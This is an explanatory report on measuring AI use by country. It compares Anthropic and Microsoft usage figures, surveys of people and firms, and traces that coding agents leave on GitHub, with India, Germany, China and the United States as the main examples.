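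Many countries are exceptions to the link between income and user share. Japan's GDP per person is more than seven times Jordan's, but in the first half of 2025 its user share was 16.7% and Jordan's was 25.4%. The United States also has a lower user share than expected for its income. Misra and colleagues suggest public opinion, education, the use of AI at work and regulation as possible reasons, but don't test them.

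Income explains less than half of the American lead over Germany in Claude use. American GDP per person is about 1.5 times Germany's. If use rises 0.7% for each 1% rise in GDP per person, Americans should use Claude about 1.3 times as much as Germans, but they use it nearly twice as much. Income is even worse at explaining the difference between France and Germany, because France is poorer but uses Claude slightly more.

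A more basic problem with income as an explanation for the code study's ranking is that India is by far the poorest of the six countries, but its AI-written share is higher than Russia's and China's. Misra and colleagues list GDP per person as $2,481 in India, $12,614 in China and $13,817 in Russia. If the AI-written share varied with income as Claude use does, then based on Germany's 23%, India's would be less than 3% instead of 20%.

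Income could still matter if blocked access held back China and Russia. Without the blocks, their AI-written shares might fall between those of India, which is poorer, and France and Germany, which are richer, a range of 20% to about 23.5%. On this assumption, the blocks, measurement error and other factors specific to the two countries together account for 8 to 11.5 points of China's 17-point gap with the United States and 5 to 8.5 points of Russia's 14-point gap. The earlier estimates of 10 and 7 points, which ignored income, fall within these ranges.

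### India's many programmers and few users

India had the second-highest use of Claude in August 2025, at 7.2% of the world total, but its index of 0.27 means that it used Claude only about a quarter as much as its population would predict. In Anthropic's brief on India, based on 975,160 conversations from a week in November 2025, India was still second in total use, with 5.8%, but ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per person.

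In the November data, 45.2% of the tasks Indians brought to Claude were related to software, the highest share of any country. Four places, Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, accounted for 52% of Indian use, although about a fifth of Indians live there. They include Mumbai, Chennai and Bangalore, where much of the country's technology industry is based. Anthropic concludes that the established technology workforce drives most of India's use.

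India uses Claude much less per person than the United States, even for programming alone. Appel and colleagues report that coding made up over half of India's use in August, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Adjusting India's index for this gives coding use per working-age person of about 0.27 × 0.50 / 0.36, or 0.4 times the world average. If coding's share of use in the United States is close to the world average, the US figure is 3.6, nine times India's.

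Yet India's AI-written share is 69% of the American share. The large difference between these ratios comes mostly from their denominators. Anthropic divides by all working-age people, including farmers and shopkeepers who don't program. The code study divides by functions, which all come from programmers with GitHub accounts. Most of the reasons a poor country has few AI users, such as a lack of computers, internet access or office jobs, don't apply to these programmers.

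For the same reason, the size of India's software industry can't explain its AI-written share. If India had twice as many programmers and they used AI in the same way, total AI use and the number of functions would both double, so the share would stay the same. The industry could still affect the share if it changes what the typical programmer does. For example, programmers who build software for foreign clients might use the same tools as those clients, or might face stricter rules about sending code to an AI company.

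Indians delegate more decisions to Claude than users worldwide do, which may raise their share of AI-written code. Anthropic rates their delegation at 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.38 worldwide. Appel and colleagues found the same tendency in low-use countries generally, even after accounting for the kinds of task people bring. A complete function that a programmer requests and pastes in adds to the AI-written share, but a fix made by hand after Claude explains an error does not. Greater delegation might therefore partly make up for a smaller number of users.

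Cost is probably the most plausible way for lower incomes to limit Indian programmers' use of AI. In 2024, GitHub Copilot cost individuals $10 a month, or $120 a year, which is about 5% of GDP per person in India and 0.2% in Germany. Indian programmers earn more than the average Indian, and free tools were available, though usually with limits on use. Some Indian programmers may therefore have used AI for a few difficult functions a day while Americans with a subscription left it on all the time. Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures don't test this, but comparing how much code AI writes for paying and non-paying programmers in India and the United States would.

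Anthropic and Microsoft both sell AI and have commercial reasons to prefer certain results. Anthropic describes India's low use per person as an opportunity, and estimates that Claude makes Indians' tasks 15 times faster, from 3.8 hours to about 15 minutes. That estimate is useful for marketing Claude, but it is hard to compare with the 3.6% increase in commits that Daniotti and colleagues estimate for American programmers, because it covers only the tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. Microsoft might benefit if a low American ranking persuades governments and companies to spend more on AI. Neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between France and Germany, or to put India behind the United States. Both publish their country figures, but outsiders can't check them against the underlying records.

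### Surveys of people and firms

Surveys suggest that Microsoft's user shares are too low. By November 2026, four in five people in Germany used generative AI, according to the news report *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026). Microsoft's figure for Germany in early 2026 was 31.1%, up only 2.5 points from the second half of 2025, so a few more months of growth could not explain the gap. In the United States, Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey found that nearly 40% used generative AI in late 2024, while Microsoft estimated 26.3% for the first half of 2025.

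The German survey figure is therefore about 2.6 times Microsoft's, and the American one about 1.5 times. Ling, Kale and Imas found that people understate their own AI use, which would make the true figures higher still and the difference more puzzling. Microsoft may miss a lot of use on phones. Survey respondents may also count things that Microsoft doesn't, such as AI summaries at the top of search pages.

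The two surveys took place two years apart, so they can't show whether Germans now use AI more than Americans. They do show that a ranking of countries can depend on the method. If Microsoft misses more use in Germany than in the United States, Germany could be ahead even though Microsoft's figures for the two countries are nearly equal.

Surveys of firms vary just as much. In 2026, 37% of German firms with at least 10 employees used AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) by Destatis, the national statistics office. Bitkom, the trade association for Germany's digital industry, reports 57% in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). Its members sell digital technology, so it has an interest in AI's success, but a different mix of firms or a differently worded question could produce a 20-point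 gap without any bias.

Misra and colleagues cite a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business, about three times the official German figure for 2025. This gap doesn't by itself show that German firms are far behind, because official statistics give a firm with ten employees the same weight as Volkswagen, and a survey that reaches more large companies will get a higher number. Comparing Germany or France with the United States requires the same question and the same mix of firms in each country.

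A firm that reports using AI may use it for marketing but not for programming, and its answer doesn't show how much it uses AI. In the Bitkom survey, 57% of German companies said they use AI, but nine in ten of all those surveyed consider themselves to be only at the beginning with it. The 57% is almost three times the figure from two years earlier, which implies that about a fifth of German companies used AI in 2024. AI wrote 23% of the German functions in the code study that year, but many of those came from people working on their own projects, who did not need an employer's permission.

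Surveys of workers come closer to measuring individual use. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, double the share two years earlier. The poll again covers all occupations and any level of use, including an occasional email.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and JetBrains, a company that makes code editors and sells AI tools for them, both run large annual surveys of programmers. These surveys avoid counting people who never program, but the respondents are volunteers, and programmers who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose that 60% of a country's programmers use AI and that users are twice as likely to respond as non-users. The survey would then find that 75% use AI. If another country had the same share of users, but users and non-users there were equally likely to respond,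 the survey would find 60% and show a 15-point gap that doesn't exist. The language of the questionnaire could also skew the results, since Chinese programmers who answer in English are probably more likely than others to use ChatGPT.

Asking programmers what percentage of their code AI writes would come closer to the code study's measure, but few people track this. They might count lines rather than functions, or include code they later deleted. Researchers could check the answers by surveying programmers with public GitHub projects and running the detector on their code. If French and American programmers with the same detected AI use gave very different answers, either the surveys would be a poor guide to the gap between the countries, or the detector would be working better on one country's code than on the other's.

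## Traces of coding agents on GitHub after 2024

Coding agents often label their commits, so researchers can count some AI-assisted code without surveying programmers or inferring AI use from how the code is written. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, names Claude as a co-author in its commits unless the programmer has turned this off. Agents only became common in 2025, so most of these labels date from after the period covered by the *Science* study's data.

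### The marks and what they miss

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, compiled 196 patterns that reveal 63 agents. Some agents appear as the author or co-author of a commit. Others read instructions from a file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Codex, OpenAI's agent, typically works on a branch (a separate line of changes to a project) whose name starts with "codex/". Some pull requests (proposed changes to a project) are also labeled with the agent's name.

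These marks are reliable when present. The researchers checked about 400 commits, 400 files and 400 pull requests that their patterns had flagged. They found clear false positives in 2% of the commits, 0.25% of the pull requests and none of the files, although a few cases were borderline.

Code copied from ChatGPT carries no mark, and neither does a Copilot suggestion that a programmer accepts while typing, although the *Science* study's detector might recognise both. Programmers can also turn off an agent's signature, or let the agent write the code and then commit it themselves. Some projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they accept it, which can erase the agent's name. Counts of marks are therefore lower bounds on the number of commits made with AI. They also don't show how much of each commit AI wrote.

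Searching for only one kind of mark can miss nearly all of a coding agent's commits. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories on GitHub and similar sites. In data up to late 2025, they found 28,154 commits under Claude Code's own account. When they also searched the text of commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many.

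Agents also differ in where they leave traces. Khosravani and Mockus could find only 843 commits by Codex, although it had opened 814,522 pull requests in a dataset they used for comparison. Claude Code had only 5,137 pull requests in that dataset, and a search of pull requests missed 79% of the projects where they had found Claude Code through commits.

This could easily distort a comparison between countries. Suppose that 100 projects in each of two countries use an agent, but the countries prefer different ones. If a search of commits finds every Claude Code project and no Codex projects, while a search of pull requests finds every Codex project and 21% of the Claude Code projects, the results are:

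| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects using Claude Code | 80 | 20 |
| Projects using Codex | 20 | 80 |
| Found by searching commits | 80 | 20 |
| Found by searching pull requests | 37 | 84 |

Either country can appear to be far ahead, even though they have the same number of projects using agents.

### How many projects use agents

Robbes and colleagues studied 128,018 fairly established GitHub projects for *Agentic Much?*, first released in January 2026 and since updated. Each project had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars, which users give to projects they like. By 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the projects had agent files or mentioned them in a list of files to exclude. Another 12,951 projects had traces of agents only in their commits or pull requests, bringing the total to 22.20%.

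The researchers also made a higher estimate, 28.66%, to allow for hidden use. Only 61.03% of the projects with signs of agent files also had marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same proportion of agent users among the other projects, the 12,951 projects represent about 21,220 (12,951 / 0.6103). The researchers call this a very rough approximation because nobody can observe the missing projects.

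The 22% to 29% figures count every project with at least one mark, so they don't measure the share of code that AI wrote. Among projects with marked commits, the median project had marks on 6.7% of its commits since it adopted agents. In a much broader set of projects with at least one marked commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that the marked share of all commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

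Both figures are far below the 29% that the *Science* study estimated for American Python functions at the end of 2024, though AI use almost certainly did not fall in the meantime. The two figures count commits rather than functions and cover projects from all over the world, but much of the difference probably comes from AI-written code without a mark.

Agents are much more common in new projects than in older ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025. By early April 2026, between 71.83% and 76.15% of them had adopted agents. Adoption among the older projects had risen by about four points in six weeks, to between 26.46% and 32.89%. Among projects with agent files, 41.2% of the new ones had agent marks on more than a fifth of their commits,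 compared with 21.1% of the older ones.

The sample probably overstates how common agents are in new projects generally, because a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. But the researchers also found signs that they were missing a lot of agent use in the new projects they studied. The median commit they classified as human-written added 29 lines in the new projects, compared with 10 in the older ones. They thought it implausible that people had suddenly started writing so much more per commit, and suspected that agents had made many of these commits without signing them.

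Neither paper compares countries, but *Agentic Much?* compares organisations. Agent files appeared in 25.8% of Microsoft's projects and 9.9% of Google's, and in 22.8% of Alibaba's and 7.8% of Tencent's. The two American companies differed about as much as the two Chinese ones, so these figures give little reason to treat a company's home country as a guide to its use of agents. However, the Chinese figures come from fewer than 60 projects each.

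### How agents change output

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much more developers produce after they adopt AI tools. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and worked out when each one started using AI by combining public traces of AI use with Microsoft's confidential Copilot usage records.

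They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same period who showed no sign of using AI would have made a less reliable comparison, because many of them might have been using it without leaving a trace.

Autocomplete tools, such as the original Copilot, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They also found more new apps in online stores since mid-2025, but no increase in the use of new apps.

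As with the *Science* study's productivity estimate, ambitious new projects could raise both AI use and output. But when the researchers applied the same method to two coding tools that don't use AI, they found very small effects, so such projects probably don't explain most of the increase.

The main estimates combine developers from different countries, so they don't show which countries gained most. They do suggest that a gap in agent use between two countries could now affect the number of commits much more than the *Science* study's estimate of 3.6% for a 29% AI share would imply. The effect on finished software would be smaller.

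Agents could also raise a country's AI-written share quickly without attracting more users. If half of a country's programmers adopted all three kinds of tool and made 180% more commits while the others made as many as before, the adopters' share of all commits would rise from 50% to 74%.

### GitHub's activity counts

Total activity on GitHub increased greatly over the same period. According to Microsoft, developers made 380 million pushes (code uploads) in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than the 213 million a year earlier. They also created 21.3 million new repositories, a 45% increase. Pull requests linked to AI agents rose about 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

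The pull requests are direct evidence that people were using agents more. The pushes include code that people wrote themselves, so we can't use the 78% increase to calculate what share of the code AI wrote.

Microsoft's report gives a separate growth rate only for Japan, where pushes rose by 129%. Microsoft links the rise to AI models' improved Japanese. This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft doesn't show how many of the extra pushes contained AI-written code. Japan also wasn't in the *Science* study, and Microsoft chose it as an example of rapid growth, so its growth rate is weak evidence of what happened in France or India.

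GitHub publishes quarterly counts for other countries in its Innovation Graph. In the first quarter of 2026, India had more than 26.7 million developers, who uploaded code more than 44.6 million times, according to Open Source For You. But these counts also combine AI-written and human-written code.

### Where agent users are

Amplifying, which runs a public index of coding agents, has an online map of agent use in 64 countries, based on data from 4 October to 2 November 2026. By default, the map colours each country by the agent with the most users there. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, the locations come from the GitHub profiles of people whose pull requests carry an agent's mark. The *Science* study also used profile locations, but it sampled programmers whether or not they used AI.

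The map shows only relative shares. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States had 10.6% of the agent users whose location was known. This is not the percentage of American programmers who used agents. Determining whether they used agents more than programmers elsewhere would require knowing the American share of all active programmers with a known location.

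India had 7.2% of the users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, whose location is known. Its 26.7 million developers are roughly 15% of the 180 million that GitHub had in October 2025. India therefore had about half as many Cursor users as expected from its number of developers. This comparison is rough, since many accounts are inactive and most agent users don't state a location.

The figures for Jules, Google's agent, are even less helpful because they conflict. Amplifying puts India's share of Jules users at 16.8% in one passage, but elsewhere gives India and the United States 7.8% each. The first figure would mean that Indian developers use Jules slightly more than developers worldwide, and the second that they use it about half as much.

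China had 19.2% of Codex's located users, even though OpenAI doesn't support access from there. Some of these people may have moved abroad without updating their profiles, but most probably hadn't. Blocked access evidently didn't keep Chinese programmers away from Codex altogether. But China has a very large number of programmers, so they could still use agents less on average than American programmers do.

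Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* may also miss much of the use of Chinese agents. It attributes about 99,000 commits and pull requests to Alibaba's Qwen Code, out of 136.1 million for all agents. That could mean few people use Qwen Code on GitHub, or that it rarely leaves a trace. Of the 34 agents Amplifying tracks, 12 leave no public trace that it can count.

### No repeat of the six-country comparison

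As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the six-country comparison using code from 2025 or 2026. The available counts show that agents spread quickly after the period covered by the *Science* study, but they don't show whether the American lead over any of the other five countries grew or shrank.

The nearest recent figure for Python, the language in the study, is worldwide. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 23.9% of public pull requests in Python projects in July 2026, and on 22% across the 32 languages it tracks. In GitHub's own data, agents' share of pull requests was above 40% by September. Some of the difference may come from growth over the summer, or from private projects if GitHub's figure includes them, but unmarked agent use could also explain a large part of it.

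Researchers could get much closer to repeating the *Science* study by choosing programmers at random in each country and measuring how many of their commits and pull requests have marks left by coding agents. They would need to search both, because programmers in different countries prefer different agents, which leave marks in different places. The results could still mislead if programmers in one country hide their AI use more often. Someone in China who uses Claude despite Anthropic's restrictions, for instance, might have an extra reason to turn off its signature. Running an updated version of the study's detector on the same programmers' code would help show how much AI-written code the marks miss in each country.
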